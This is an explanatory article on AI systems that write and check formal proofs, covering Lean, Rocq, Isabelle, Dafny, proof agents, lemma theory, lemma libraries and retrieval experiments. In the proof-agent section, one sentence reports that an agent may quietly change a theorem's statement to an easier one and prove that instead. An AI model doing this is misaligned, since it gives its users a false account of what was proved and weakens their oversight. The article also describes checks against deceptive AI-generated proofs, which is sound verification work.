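# AI-generated formal proofs: lemma libraries, proof-checker feedback, and what the proofs can be trusted to show

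## How proofs are written and checked by computer

A formal proof is written in a language exact enough for a computer program, called a proof assistant, to check every step. The best-known proof assistants are Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle. Mathematicians use them to state theorems and check the proofs, and software engineers use them to prove that a program meets its specification, the formal statement of what the program must do.

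Writing such proofs by hand is slow because the author cannot skip any steps. AI systems now do much of the writing. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) describes taking roughly ten hours of Lean classes before trying, in February 2026, to get language models to formalize research papers. Within a month, Taylor and a collaborator had Lean versions of two of their papers.

The AI systems rely heavily on reusing lemmas and revising failed proofs. A lemma is a proved statement that serves as a step in proving others, and a stored collection of lemmas is called a lemma library. The largest for Lean is Mathlib, which human experts review and which, according to Taylor, has over two million lines. When a proof fails, the proof assistant returns an error message, and the model reads it and tries again. Experiments can measure how much each practice contributes, but how far anyone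 should rely on the finished proof depends partly on things that no proof assistant can check.

### Statements, tactics and the kernel

Work in a proof assistant begins with a formal statement: the theorem as it stands in the assistant's language, as distinct from its proof and from its wording in prose. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, in *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, use the inequality between the geometric and arithmetic means of two numbers as their first example. With the variables renamed, it looks like this:

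```
theorem am_gm (x y : ℝ) (hx : 0 ≤ x) (hy : 0 ≤ y) :
    √(x * y) ≤ (x + y) / 2 := by
  sorry
```

The first line names the theorem, introduces two real numbers, and adds two hypotheses, `hx` and `hy`, that neither number is negative. The conclusion follows the colon. The proof belongs after `:=`, but here the placeholder `sorry` stands in for it. Lean accepts the file with a warning. Rocq's equivalent of `sorry` is `Admitted`.

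A user normally builds a proof with tactics, which are commands that transform a goal. A goal is something still to prove, together with the hypotheses available for proving it. According to the Lean textbook on functional programming, a tactic either fails with an error or replaces the goal with zero or more new ones. The proof is complete when no goals remain. In an example from the Lean tutorial on theorem proving, the hypotheses are `hp : p` and `hq : q`, and the goal is "p and (q and p)". The tactic `apply And.intro` splits this into two goals, "p" and "q and p". The tactic `exact hp` closes the first. Applying `And.intro` again splits the second into "q" and "p", which `hq` and `hp` close. The Rocq manual calls this backward reasoning, since the user starts from the theorem and works back to things already known.

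Tactics can be complicated programs and may have bugs, so Lean and Rocq do not accept a tactic's success as proof. As the tactics run, they build a proof term, a complete record of the argument in a much smaller core language. For the example above, the term is `⟨hp, hq, hp⟩`. A part of the proof assistant called the kernel then checks that term. In these systems a statement is a type and a proof of it is an object of that type, so the kernel checks a proof by type checking, much as a compiler checks that a function declared to return an integer does return one.

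The Rocq manual calls the principle behind this separation the de Bruijn criterion, which is to keep the code that everyone must trust small, however complex the code around it becomes. It does not matter whether a proof comes from an expert, a faulty plug-in or a language model guessing at random, because each must produce a term that passes the same check, and a wrong argument produces a term of the wrong type. Users also don't have to rely on a single kernel, because Lean can export its proof terms for other programs to check. *What is the kernel?*, a guide to writing such a checker, describes the job as more than an afternoon's work but within an amateur's reach. Carneiro (2024), in *Lean4Lean*, built a complete checker in Lean itself, which runs 20 to 50 percent slower than Lean's original kernel and can check all of Mathlib.

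Isabelle also limits trust to a small kernel, but uses a different design, known as LCF. Its kernel provides a small set of functions, one for each basic rule of inference. No other code can create a theorem object, so every tactic has to use those functions. Both designs still depend on a small amount of code being correct. *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* points out that one incorrect inference function breaks an LCF kernel, just as an incorrect checker breaks a kernel that reads proof terms.

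### Verifiers that call a solver

Dafny and Verus, like proof assistants, can be used to verify software, but they leave more of the proving to an automatic solver. A programmer writes code (in Dafny's own language, or in Rust for Verus) and annotates each function with what it requires of its inputs and what it ensures about its outputs. The tool converts the code and annotations into logical formulas called verification conditions and passes them to the solver, Z3. If Z3 proves them all, the program meets its specification. Often the programmer writes no proof at all, and the Dafny guide to verification presents this as the ordinary case.

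Z3 sometimes fails to prove true statements, because no algorithm can decide every formula of this kind. Verus' *SMT solving and automation* lists the usual causes. Z3 has difficulty with "for all" and "there exists", it cannot in general find the statement needed for a proof by induction, and Verus stops it when it reaches its computation limit. Dafny's guide adds that a proof that succeeds today may fail after a small edit elsewhere in the program. This happens because the solver makes many arbitrary choices as it searches, and incidental details such as the names of definitions and their order in the file can affect those choices.

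Dafny's feedback is also less detailed than a proof assistant's, with no list of transformed goals to read. When Dafny cannot prove an assertion, it reports the location and describes what it was trying to prove there. When the solver runs out of time, Dafny by default names only the definition it was working on. The programmer can help by supplying intermediate facts. If the solver cannot get from A to C, asserting some B in between may be enough. For harder material, such as multiplication of variables, the guide recommends many small lemmas, each building on the last.

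The lecture notes *Automated verification with SMT* describe Dafny as translating code, specification and proof into one big formula and using a solver, Z3, to check whether it is always true. In ordinary use, no small kernel re-checks the answer, so the user has to trust both the translation software and Z3 instead, and both are large.

### An example: reversing a list twice

Reversing a list twice gives back the original list. This theorem is obvious, but its formal proof needs three lemmas that are not apparent from its statement. *Programming and Proving in Isabelle/HOL* (Nipkow, 2021) works through the proof and shows Isabelle's output at every step.

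Write `[]` for the empty list, `x :: xs` for the list with first element `x` and remainder `xs`, and `xs ++ ys` for two lists joined end to end. Two equations define joining, and two more define reversal:

```
[] ++ ys         = ys
(x :: xs) ++ ys  = x :: (xs ++ ys)

rev []           = []
rev (x :: xs)    = rev xs ++ [x]
```

The natural way to prove the theorem `rev (rev xs) = xs` is by induction, which means proving it for the empty list, then proving that if it holds for `xs`, it also holds for `x :: xs`. After the command `induction xs`, Isabelle shows two goals.

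```
1. rev (rev []) = []
2. rev (rev xs) = xs  ⟹  rev (rev (x :: xs)) = x :: xs
```

The arrow separates what the user may assume (the induction hypothesis) from what remains to prove. Next comes `auto`, a tactic that simplifies every goal as far as it can by applying known equations from left to right. The first goal disappears. The second shrinks and sticks:

```
1. rev (rev xs) = xs  ⟹  rev (rev xs ++ [x]) = x :: xs
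```

Induction alone does not finish this proof. The hypothesis concerns `rev (rev xs)`, but the goal has `++ [x]` between the two reversals, so the hypothesis does not apply. The proof also needs a fact about how reversal acts on joined lists.

Finding the right form of that fact takes some skill, and *Discovering and Generalizing Lemmas* (2025), from the university course CSCI H343 Data Structures, shows how to get there from the leftover goal. The most literal candidate is `rev (rev xs ++ [x]) = [x] ++ rev (rev xs)`. It would close the gap, but the inner `rev xs` plays no part in it, so the notes replace it with an arbitrary list. That gives `rev (xs ++ [x]) = [x] ++ rev xs`, which is already enough for the theorem. They then let `[x]` be any list as well and arrive at the helper lemma

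```
rev (xs ++ ys) = rev ys ++ rev xs
```

The literal candidate is true, but a direct induction on it gets stuck because the next case has two elements after the inner reversal and the hypothesis covers only one. A more general lemma can be easier to prove by induction because its induction hypothesis is also more general.

In Isabelle, Nipkow puts the helper lemma before the theorem and again tries induction followed by `auto`, but this doesn't prove even the empty case.

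```
1. rev ys = rev ys ++ []
```

The definition of `++` covers an empty list on the left, and nothing yet covers one on the right. So there has to be another lemma, `xs ++ [] = xs`, which induction and `auto` prove at once. With it in place the helper lemma gets through its first case and halts at the second:

```
1. rev (xs ++ ys) = rev ys ++ rev xs  ⟹
   (rev ys ++ rev xs) ++ [x] = rev ys ++ (rev xs ++ [x])
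```

The two sides differ only in their brackets. The missing fact is that joining is associative, `(xs ++ ys) ++ zs = xs ++ (ys ++ zs)`, and this too goes through without trouble. Now the helper lemma succeeds, and then the theorem. The step that had been stuck comes out as

```
rev (rev xs ++ [x])  =  rev [x] ++ rev (rev xs)    by the helper lemma
                     =  [x] ++ xs                  by the hypothesis
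                     =  x :: xs                    by the definition of ++
```

Nipkow marks each lemma as a simplification rule, so `auto` can apply it in later proofs without anyone naming it. In this simplest form of reuse, the lemmas about brackets and empty lists are proved once and can then be used in every later proof about joined lists. The standard libraries of Lean and Isabelle already contain the helper lemma, so in practice nobody has to prove it again.

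A proof can get stuck because the statement is false rather than because a lemma is missing. In an exchange about this theorem on the Lean community's forum (Weird and Van de Velde, 2025), Weird had rewritten the definition of reversal and forgotten to reverse the remainder of the list. The resulting function only moves the first element to the end, so applying it twice to `[1, 2, 3]` gives `[3, 1, 2]`. Van de Velde replied, "It can be difficult to prove things that are false". Lean's goal display looks much the same whether a lemma is missing or the statement is false, so the person or model reading it has to work out which.

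### History up to 2024

For most of the history of proof assistants, people did that reading and wrote the libraries line by line. Isabelle's users built the Archive of Formal Proofs, and Lean's users built Mathlib. Tactics such as `auto` handled routine steps, but people still chose the lemmas and the overall plan.

Learned tactic prediction came next. *From Chatbot to Proof Agent*, a summer-school lecture (Stoskopf, 2026), begins its account in 2020 with GPT-f, a language model by Polu and Sutskever for the formal system Metamath. Given a goal, GPT-f proposed several possible next steps. The checker discarded the invalid ones, and the search continued from the surviving goal the model rated most likely. Training on general text before any formal proofs raised GPT-f's score by 11 points. In 2023, LeanDojo added lemma retrieval, also called premise selection, in which the system picks lemmas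 from the library that are likely to help with the current goal before proposing a step. COPRA, the same year, used a general-purpose language model in the loop of proposing and checking steps. Progress was slow at first. On miniF2F, a set of 488 competition problems split evenly between development and testing, Stoskopf reports scores of 24.6 percent for an early Lean version of GPT-f, 25.0 percent for LeanDojo's prover and 30.7 percent for COPRA.

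The third approach was to generate the whole proof at once. DeepSeek-Prover (2024) used a model to translate informal problems into formal statements, generated complete proofs in bulk, kept those that the kernel accepted, and trained the next version of the model on them. This helped overcome a shortage of training data, since human-written formal libraries run to only a few million lines. However, some of the translated statements were degenerate or did not match the original problem. In July 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, together with a geometry system, solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a silver-medal score. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some problems took up to three days of computation.

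A system that writes the whole proof at once is easy to run many times in parallel, but it gets no feedback until the attempt is over. A system that predicts one tactic at a time gets feedback after every step but has to call the model far more often. This makes success rates hard to compare, since one system may have used more computation or money. A compute-matched comparison avoids the problem by allowing each system the same amount of computation or money. Stoskopf notes that by 2026 the best systems had solved nearly all of the miniF2F benchmark and no longer kept to either method.

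### The proof agent

Those newer systems are proof agents, which are language models with tools for reading files, searching for lemmas, editing proofs and running the checker. Stoskopf divides an agent into a model, which proposes the next action, and a harness, the ordinary software around it. The harness runs the tools, records what has failed, sets the budget and determines when to stop.

An agent proving the double-reversal theorem in Lean reads the goal, writes an induction followed by simplification, and runs the checker. The checker feedback gives the error, its location in the file, and the goal still unproved, here `rev (rev xs ++ [x]) = x :: xs`. The agent then searches the library for a lemma about reversing joined lists. If the file uses Lean's own definition of reversal, the search finds `List.reverse_append`, which the next attempt can use. If the file defines reversal itself,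 as Nipkow's does, the library may have no such lemma. The agent then states the lemma and tries to prove it, which also involves showing that appending the empty list changes nothing and that appended lists can be regrouped. This cycle of proposing a proof, reading the feedback and revising is called the repair loop.

Not every error is as informative as a leftover goal. Some mean that the assistant could not parse the text, others that a lemma was applied to the wrong kind of object, others only that time ran out. Even so, the case for a loop is easy to make with arithmetic. If a model gets each step right 95 percent of the time and a proof takes 50 steps, Stoskopf calculates, an unchecked attempt comes out right throughout in about 7.7 percent of cases. A checker that catches the bad steps as they occur lets the model retry one step instead of the entire proof. (How much repair loops gain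 in practice, at equal cost, is a matter for the experiments.)

Most current agents edit the proof as a text file, which is clumsy. Xu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree*, describe how such an agent makes one tool call to edit the file, another to run the checker, another to read the code around the reported line, and often a fourth to look up the goal at that point. Each edit shifts the line numbers below it. Each call also resends the whole conversation to the model, which accounts for much of the cost. They built an agent for Isabelle that edits a tree of goals instead, so that every edit returns the goals it has changed, and it leaves much of the fine-grained reasoning to automatic solvers. On problems that both agents solved, theirs made 3.9 to 8.9 times fewer tool calls than Amazon's Isabelle agent and cost 2.3 to 4.7 times less. The two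 agents also write in different proof languages, so the form of the feedback does not explain the whole saving.

The loop can run for a very long time. Stoskopf reports an experiment by Baudart and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.6, working in Rocq, proved ten of the twelve problems from the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates, using 12,427 tool calls and about 1.9 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The loop can also go wrong. An agent may alternate between two versions of a file, each undoing the other, or keep relying on a false assumption through every iteration. It may also change the statement to an easier one without saying so, and prove that instead.

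### What acceptance means

When Lean accepts a theorem, the editor shows two blue check marks beside it. According to the Lean reference manual, these mean that the kernel has accepted a proof of that formal statement from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. An axiom is a statement that the proof assistant accepts without proof. More generally, if a proof assistant's kernel is correct, acceptance means that the formal statement follows from the listed assumptions. This rules out skipped cases and misapplied lemmas, whether the proof has ten lines or a million, but it leaves three questions open.

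A formal statement is faithful if it agrees with what people intended. Liehr and colleagues warn that a Lean certificate does not show that a statement means what its reader thinks. For example, someone might offer `rev (rev xs) = xs` as the specification of a reversal function, but a function that returns every list unchanged also satisfies it. The kernel would correctly accept a proof of this, because the fault lies in what the author chose to prove.

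A reader has to judge whether a proof's assumptions are acceptable. An assumption is anything the proof takes as given: a hypothesis of the theorem, an axiom, a result nobody has proved yet or, for software, a belief about the hardware the program will run on. Lean's blue marks for a completed proof still appear if a lemma deep in an imported file rests on `sorry`, the placeholder for a missing proof. The command `#print axioms` reveals the gap, because Lean records each placeholder as an axiom. It also lists the three standard axioms of Lean's logic, which the manual regards as harmless, and any others that an author has added. It does not list the theorem's own hypotheses, which a reader has to find in the statement.

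A proof checker is sound if it never accepts a proof of something false. Lean's kernel is small, but like any software it can have bugs, and in July 2026 Lean (2026) fixed one that would have let a malicious program prove any statement. The reference manual recommends stronger checks for proofs whose authors may be trying to deceive, including unreviewed AI-generated proofs. A person writes the statement in a separate, trusted file. The comparator tool then builds the submitted proof in isolation, confirms that it proves that exact statement, and replays it through Lean's kernel, an independently written checker, or both.

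## What theory says about lemmas and step-by-step checking

If several later steps use the same lemma, the whole proof gets shorter, because the lemma's own proof appears only once. The checker can also accept or reject a lemma before the rest of the proof exists, which can reduce the work of finding a proof even if only one later step uses the lemma.

### Lemmas as cuts

Logicians call the use of a lemma a cut. The cut rule joins two derivations. If A follows from some assumptions Γ, and C follows from other assumptions Δ together with A, then C follows from Γ and Δ alone:

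```
Γ ⊢ A        Δ, A ⊢ C
----------------------
       Γ, Δ ⊢ C
```

A cut uses a lemma A to reach a conclusion in which A no longer appears. In Lean, the `have` tactic makes a cut by proving an intermediate claim and naming it so the rest of the proof can use it.

In 1935 Gerhard Gentzen proved that lemmas are dispensable in principle. By his cut elimination theorem, any derivation in the standard calculi for first-order logic can be rewritten without cuts, the steps that apply a lemma. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) gives a version of the proof. It moves each cut up through the derivation until the steps directly above it build the lemma on one side and take it apart on the other, then replaces the cut with cuts on the lemma's parts. For instance, a cut on "B and D" becomes one cut on B and another on D. The parts are simpler than the whole, so the process eventually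 stops.

Every formula in a cut-free proof is part of the theorem, except that terms may replace its variables. A program searching for such a proof therefore never has to invent a statement. But a cut can introduce any statement as a lemma, and the theory gives no method for choosing a good one. Experiments are needed to test whether a language model can find the right lemma.

The price of doing without lemmas is length. A chain of doublings shows how the growth begins. Suppose that P(x) implies P(x + 1) for every number x. Applying this rule twice proves lemma 1, that P(x) implies P(x + 2). Applying lemma 1 twice, at x and then at x + 2, proves lemma 2, that P(x) implies P(x + 4). Each further lemma uses the previous one twice:

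| Lemma | What it proves | Uses of the original rule when unfolded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | P(x) implies P(x + 2) | 2 |
| 2 | P(x) implies P(x + 4) | 4 |
| 3 | P(x) implies P(x + 8) | 8 |
| 20 | P(x) implies P(x + 1,048,576) | 1,048,576 |

The argument takes 20 proofs of two steps each with lemmas, but over a million steps if every use of a lemma is replaced by its proof. This comparison excludes proofs by induction, which would prove lemma 20 directly. *Algorithmic Introduction of Quantified Cuts* (2014) proves a similar result for a sequence of theorems numbered by n. Every cut-free (lemma-free) proof of the nth theorem is longer than 2^n, but an algorithm that inserts lemmas into the shortest one produces a proof whose length grows in proportion to n.

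Richard Statman in 1979 and Vladimir Orevkov in 1982 found much faster growth. *Unsound Inferences Make Proofs Shorter* (2016) uses Statman's sequence of statements, in which the ith statement has a proof of size polynomial in i that uses cuts, but no elementary function of i bounds the size of its shortest cut-free proof. *Proof Theory of Quantifier Shifts* (2026) states Orevkov's result in the same form. The elementary functions include 2^i, 2^(2^i) and every tower of exponentials of fixed height, so the cut-free proofs eventually outgrow all of these. A tower of five 2s already has 19,729 digits. Such growth is possible because removing one cut can create others. The lemma's proof may end up where it takes another proof as its input, which creates a new cut to remove and more copying.

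Few real proofs come anywhere near this. A lemma shortens a proof only if it has more than one use, and Aryal gives the exact condition. Suppose a lemma's proof has size s and later steps use the lemma u times. Without the lemma, the proof contains u copies, of total size us. With it, there is one copy, plus u references and one step to introduce the name, or s + u + 1 in all. The lemma makes the proof shorter when

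```
(u − 1) · s > u + 1
```

A ten-step lemma used twice reduces 20 steps to 13. A lemma used only once makes the proof two steps longer, whatever its length.

Aryal measured the cuts, or intermediate claims, inside proofs from Mathlib and from 96 projects in OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics. Some Mathlib proofs contain hundreds of nested cuts and would be 2^300 to 2^450 times larger without them. But 74 percent of Mathlib's cuts are used only once, and sharing repeated steps could halve the length of only about 2 percent of its proofs. Cuts were less effective in the AI-written proofs, making 40 percent of them longer, compared with 13 percent in Mathlib. The AI-written proofs also achieved only 31 percent of the shortening available from naming repeated steps, compared with 73 percent in Mathlib. Part of that gap comes from automatic tactics, which write long, repetitive passages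 into a proof. Among proofs that don't use these tactics, the AI-written ones achieved 55 percent of the available shortening and Mathlib's achieved 86 percent.

These figures cover only claims within a single proof. The measure of available shortening counts only exact repetition, so it misses uses of a general lemma with different numbers, as in the doubling chain. When Aryal unfolded each project's own named lemmas, the median project grew about 2.1 times in Mathlib and 2.8 times in OpenAI's library, which was not a significant difference.

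### Checking one step at a time

A claim used only once can still make a proof easier to find. The arithmetic in Stoskopf's 50-step example shows why, and it applies to any proof. Suppose a model gets each of n steps right with probability p, independently of the others. Without intermediate checks, it needs 1/p^n complete attempts on average. With a check after every step, each step takes 1/p tries on average and the whole proof takes n/p. For n = 10 and p = 0.5, that is 1,024 complete attempts without the checks and 20 single-step attempts with them.

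The difference is larger still when measured in calls to the model, because each complete attempt contains ten steps. In *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, Botta, Li and colleagues (2025) count these calls in a toy problem where the model must produce a string of zeros but picks each character, 0 or 1, at random. For ten characters, their formulas give 10,240 calls with a check only at the end and 20 with a check after each character. They also prove that for some tasks, any algorithm that can't check partial outputs needs an exponential number of calls.

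However, the partial check in their model is stronger than a proof assistant's. It determines whether the output so far can still be completed correctly, whereas a proof assistant only confirms that the steps so far are valid. For example, to prove 2 < 5, an AI prover may split the goal into 2 < 7 and 7 < 5. Lean accepts the split because the two new goals together would imply the original, but the proof can't be completed from there because 7 < 5 is false.

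Even a few dead ends of this kind make the expected number of attempts grow exponentially with proof length again. Suppose the chance of a good step is still 0.5, but one in ten of the steps the checker accepts is a dead end, which becomes apparent only when the proof fails to close. Ten accepted steps then take 18 attempts on average and have a 35 percent chance of containing no dead end, so the expected total is about 52 attempts, compared with 20 without dead ends. For a proof of 50 steps, the total is about 17,500 instead of 100. A prover that detects dead ends early and backs out of them will need fewer attempts, but the kernel's feedback does not indicate when to back out.

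The n/p formula also assumes that the decomposition is correct. If the plan includes a false lemma, p is zero for that step and retrying never helps. Even a correct plan may leave nearly all the difficulty in one step. Suppose nine steps succeed 90 percent of the time and the tenth succeeds once in a thousand tries. Guessing the whole proof at once takes about 2,580 attempts, while checking each step separately takes about 1,010, nearly all of them on the hard step.

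Whether steps succeed independently of one another matters just as much. A model might be able to do every step of half the theorems in a test and no step of the others. Its average success rate per step would be 0.5, but it would prove every theorem within its reach on the first complete attempt, so checking each step separately would gain nothing.

This calculation assumes that every retry has the same chance of success as the first attempt. The checker only accepts or rejects each step, so the drop from 1,024 attempts to 20 does not depend on the wording of any error message. In practice, a message could raise p on the next try if it is useful or lower it if it is misleading. The formula cannot be used to determine which happens, so an experiment has to compare a model that reads the messages with one that simply tries again, giving both the same amount of compute.

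### The theory behind Prover Agent

*Prover Agent* (Baba, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to a system that generates its own helper lemmas. The system first tries to prove a theorem directly. If it fails, a language model proposes three lemmas, which may be steps of the eventual proof, special cases, or facts that look relevant. A prover model tries to prove each one in Lean, then tries the theorem again with the proved lemmas in its prompt. The paper reports benchmark gains from this method and offers two theoretical explanations for them.

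One explanation is that lemmas divide up the work. If a theorem has m subgoals and the model proves each with probability p, a direct proof takes on the order of 1/p^m attempts. Lemmas reduce this to the order of 1/p^s, where s is the largest number of subgoals the model must prove in one go, either in a lemma or in the final proof. For 12 subgoals and p = 0.5, a direct proof takes on the order of 4,096 attempts. Three lemmas of four subgoals each reduce this to the order of 16, but if one lemma contains nine of the subgoals, the proof takes on the order of 512. The paper proves that lemmas of equal difficulty are best.

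This explanation assumes that the lemmas cover subgoals. If they cover none, all 12 subgoals remain for the final proof and the saving disappears. The theory includes no estimate of how often a model's lemmas will cover a subgoal. In the paper's analysis of successful proofs, 42 percent of the lemmas served as subgoals. Half were special cases or demonstrated a useful technique, and this part of the theory leaves out lemmas of those kinds.

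Another assumption is that including proved subgoals in the prompt always makes their combination easier to prove. Baba and colleagues consider this typical of models trained to follow instructions. But their system has a fixed context length, so each lemma added to the prompt leaves less room for the proof.

To justify saving lemmas for hard problems, the paper proves that there is a threshold, somewhere from 0 to 1, such that lemmas cost no more than a direct proof whenever p is at or below it. The theorem allows the threshold to be zero, and then it says nothing about any theorem the model has a chance of proving. The paper's formulas show how this can happen. Let d be the chance that a lemma remains unproved after its budget runs out, k the number of lemmas, and q the chance that the model can combine the proved pieces. As p approaches zero, the bound on the cost with lemmas, as a fraction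 of the direct cost, approaches

```
d^k / q
```

provided that no single lemma contains the whole problem. With three lemmas and d = 0.1, this is 0.001/q, which is small unless the model is very bad at combining pieces. With d = 0.5 it is 0.125/q, so the formulas promise no saving if the model combines the pieces less than one time in eight.

The other explanation concerns special cases, which may help the model choose a strategy such as induction. Here the paper proves a lower bound:

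```
average chance of success  ≥  r · exp(−H + I)
```

H is the entropy, which measures the model's initial uncertainty about which strategy is right. I is the mutual information, the average amount by which the lemma results reduce that uncertainty, and r is the success rate of the worst strategy. With eight equally likely strategies and no lemmas, the bound is r/8. If the lemmas narrow the choice to two, it rises to r/2.

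But if even one of the eight strategies has no chance of working, r is zero and the bound guarantees nothing. Mutual information is also never negative, so the formula cannot represent a lemma that misleads the model. The proof rules this out by assuming that the model's probabilities are accurate, so that a strategy given a 70 percent probability of being right is right 70 percent of the time. This assumption fails if a misleading special case makes the model assign a high probability to a wrong strategy. The paper also concludes that a higher lower bound means a higher chance of success, which does not follow. The case for Prover Agent's lemmas therefore rests on its experiments.

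### When a library pays for itself

Prover Agent uses its lemmas for only one theorem. Keeping lemmas in a library for later theorems takes extra work. Someone has to prove and store them, and a prover has to search the library for each new theorem, even when it contains nothing useful.

Let B be the cost of building and storing the library, and N the number of theorems that provers later attempt with it. Suppose the library has a useful lemma for a share h of those theorems. On these it saves an average of g, after paying for the search. On the rest, the search wastes an average of c. The library pays for itself if

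```
N · (h·g − (1 − h)·c)  >  B
```

If the part in brackets is zero or negative, no amount of use will repay the cost of building.

Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI*, measured both g and c for a large Lean library of numerical analysis that AI agents had written. They took 60 statements from research papers and had the same agent prove each three times with the library and three times without. All 360 attempts succeeded. When the library held nothing substantial for the proof, access to it raised token use by 10.5 percent. Token use fell by 38.8 percent when the library held one useful result and by 56.7 percent when it held two or more.

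If theorems with and without a useful result in the library would take the same amount of work to prove without it, about 21 percent of them must have one useful result there for access to save as much work as it adds. This doesn't count the work of building the library. If half of all later theorems have one useful result in the library, access saves an average of about 14 percent of the work of a proof. A library that took as much work to build as 1,000 proofs would then have to be used for roughly 7,000 later theorems to save that much work.

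The experiment cannot give a realistic value for h, because its 60 statements came from topics the library covers. Half of them had a useful result available, but the share could be far lower for theorems chosen without the library in mind. Because the agent proved every statement both with and without the library, the results show that the library lowers costs, but not whether it lets the agent prove theorems it otherwise couldn't.

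The values of g and c may also change as a library grows, since a lemma helps only if the prover can find it. *DreamProver* (2026) reports that useful lemmas became hard to retrieve from an oversized library. A library that shortens proofs also does not necessarily reduce the computation needed to find them. *Direct cognition problem* (2026) measures these two effects separately. It calculates how much its stored fragments compress existing proofs, then tests whether they improve later searches within a fixed compute limit.

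To show that a lemma library is worth building, an experiment must count the resources used to build it, including failed attempts at lemmas, and test it on theorems chosen independently of its contents. The prover without the library should get the same total resources, including the amount used to build the library. The experiment should also record which lemmas appear in the finished proofs, because a system with a library may do better for reasons other than reusing lemmas.

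## Experiments on finding and proposing lemmas

A prover that needs a lemma can search a library for it, or state a new one and prove it. Researchers measure how much each option helps with ablations, experiments that remove one part of a working system and count the proofs it can no longer find. A few experiments instead give the system the lemmas that a human-written proof uses.

### How a retriever works

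*LeanSearch v2* (Gao, Sun et al., 2026) gives an example of why lemma retrieval is hard. The task is to prove that, for any prime p, the polynomial (x^p − 1)/(x − 1) does not factor into polynomials of lower degree with integer coefficients. The classical proof makes a substitution and applies a test called Eisenstein's criterion. Lean allows a much shorter proof, because this is a cyclotomic polynomial and Mathlib already contains a proof that cyclotomic polynomials do not factor. The short proof needs three lemmas from distant parts of Mathlib. The problem doesn't mention cyclotomic polynomials, so a search using its wording is unlikely to find all three lemmas.

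LeanSearch v2 searches by meaning instead. Beforehand, a language model writes a plain-language description of each definition and theorem in Mathlib. An embedding model then converts each description, together with the formal statement, into a vector (a long list of numbers), placing texts with similar meanings close together. At search time the same model converts the query into a vector q, and the system scores each library entry d by cosine similarity:

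```
similarity(q, d)  =  (q · d) / (|q| |d|)
```

Each entry's score is the cosine similarity between its vector and the query's, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The 50 highest-scoring entries go to a reranker, a slower model that reads the query and one candidate together and estimates the probability that the candidate is relevant. In a test with 810 queries, the right entry was among the first ten results for 66 percent of queries before reranking and 78 percent after. The top entries then go into the prover's prompt, along with the goal and, after a failed attempt, the error message.

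A single query rarely finds all the lemmas a proof needs, since they may have little in common. LeanSearch v2 therefore has a reasoning mode, in which a language model sketches a proof and writes a query for each step. A second model discards irrelevant results, and the first judges whether the library supports the sketch. If it doesn't, the first model revises the sketch, up to three times. Gao and colleagues tested this mode on 69 research-level theorems from Mathlib. On average, the first ten results covered 46 percent of the lemmas a proof needed, compared with 9 percent for the best of three tools that search from the current goal. Those tools are meant to help with the next step rather than the whole proof, so the comparison slightly favors LeanSearch v2.

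### Retrieving lemmas and retrieving proofs

In Lean, searching for lemmas from the current goal goes back to LeanDojo (2023). According to Baba and colleagues, LeanDojo also provided records of which lemmas existing proofs used and an environment where programs could interact with Lean. *RocqStar* (Kozyrev, Khramov and colleagues, 2026) reports that LeanDojo's prover did significantly better than provers without retrieval.

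Rango (2025), a prover for Rocq, also retrieves finished proofs from the same project. Unlike a list of lemmas, these proofs can show which tactics to use and in what order. Kozyrev and colleagues report that Rango proved 32 percent of the theorems in its benchmark, and that it proved 47 percent more with the proof retriever than without it.

Rango chooses proofs whose statements resemble the new theorem's statement, on the assumption that similar statements have similar proofs. Kozyrev and colleagues tested this assumption on 1.86 million pairs of theorems from IMM, a Rocq project about computer memory. They measured the distance between two proofs by counting the tactics that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one into the other, adjusted for length. The correlation between statement similarity and proof distance was only −0.15, so similar statements tended to have only slightly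 closer proofs.

Their own retriever, RocqStar, predicts which theorems will have similar proofs. Training moves the vectors of two statements together if their proofs are similar and apart if they are not. The retriever can then rank existing proofs for a new theorem using only its statement. To get enough training data, they treated the intermediate goals inside existing proofs as theorems, which gave them 76,524 statements.

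They tested RocqStar on 300 IMM theorems, giving a language model seven proofs from the same file and 12 attempts at each theorem. The baseline chose the seven proofs by counting shared words. With Claude 3.5, the results were as follows:

| Length of the human proof | Chosen by shared words | Chosen by RocqStar |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 tactics | 58% | 61% |
| 5 to 8 tactics | 28% | 36% |
| 9 to 20 tactics | 16% | 21% |

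The middle row is the 28 percent relative gain that the paper reports. Across all 300 theorems, the success rate rises from about 38 to 43 percent. The standard deviation over three runs was three to five points, so some of the differences may be due to chance, although GPT-4o showed a similar pattern.

The baseline also received seven proofs, so this experiment measures the value of better ranking, not of retrieval itself. RocqStar had trained on other material from IMM and might do less well on an unfamiliar project. Its advantage was smaller inside a proof agent, which proved 33 of 50 theorems with RocqStar and 31 when Kozyrev and colleagues replaced it with the shared-word method.

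### Provers with and without retrieval

Gao and colleagues compared Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance as a prover with and without retrieval, giving it eight rounds to revise each proof in response to the errors Lean reported. On FATE-H, a set of 100 graduate-level algebra problems, it solved 4 without retrieval, between 7 and 16 with four other retrieval methods, and 20 with LeanSearch v2's reasoning mode. But the reasoning mode also makes extra model calls to plan the proof, and the baseline got no extra computation to match, so some of the gain may come from the planning.

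Xu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Lean Graph Search for Formal Theorem Proving*, provide better evidence because they report results at several budgets. Their retriever, LeanGraphSearch, begins with the library entries that match a query and follows links to the lemmas and definitions on which those entries depend. It repeatedly updates a list of scores p:

```
p  ←  r · v + (1 − r) · p · P
```

Here v holds the original relevance scores, P passes each entry's score on to its dependencies, and r is the share of the score that returns to the original matches at each step. A small correction handles entries with no dependencies. A lemma that several matches depend on can therefore rank highly even if its wording is nothing like the query's.

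With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the prover, the number of FATE-H problems solved was:

| Retrieval | 8 rounds | 16 rounds | 32 rounds | Relative cost of the full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 42 | 47 | 1.00 |
| LeanGraphSearch, standard mode | 53 | 69 | 71 | 1.09 |
| LeanGraphSearch, reasoning mode | 56 | 70 | 75 | 1.37 |

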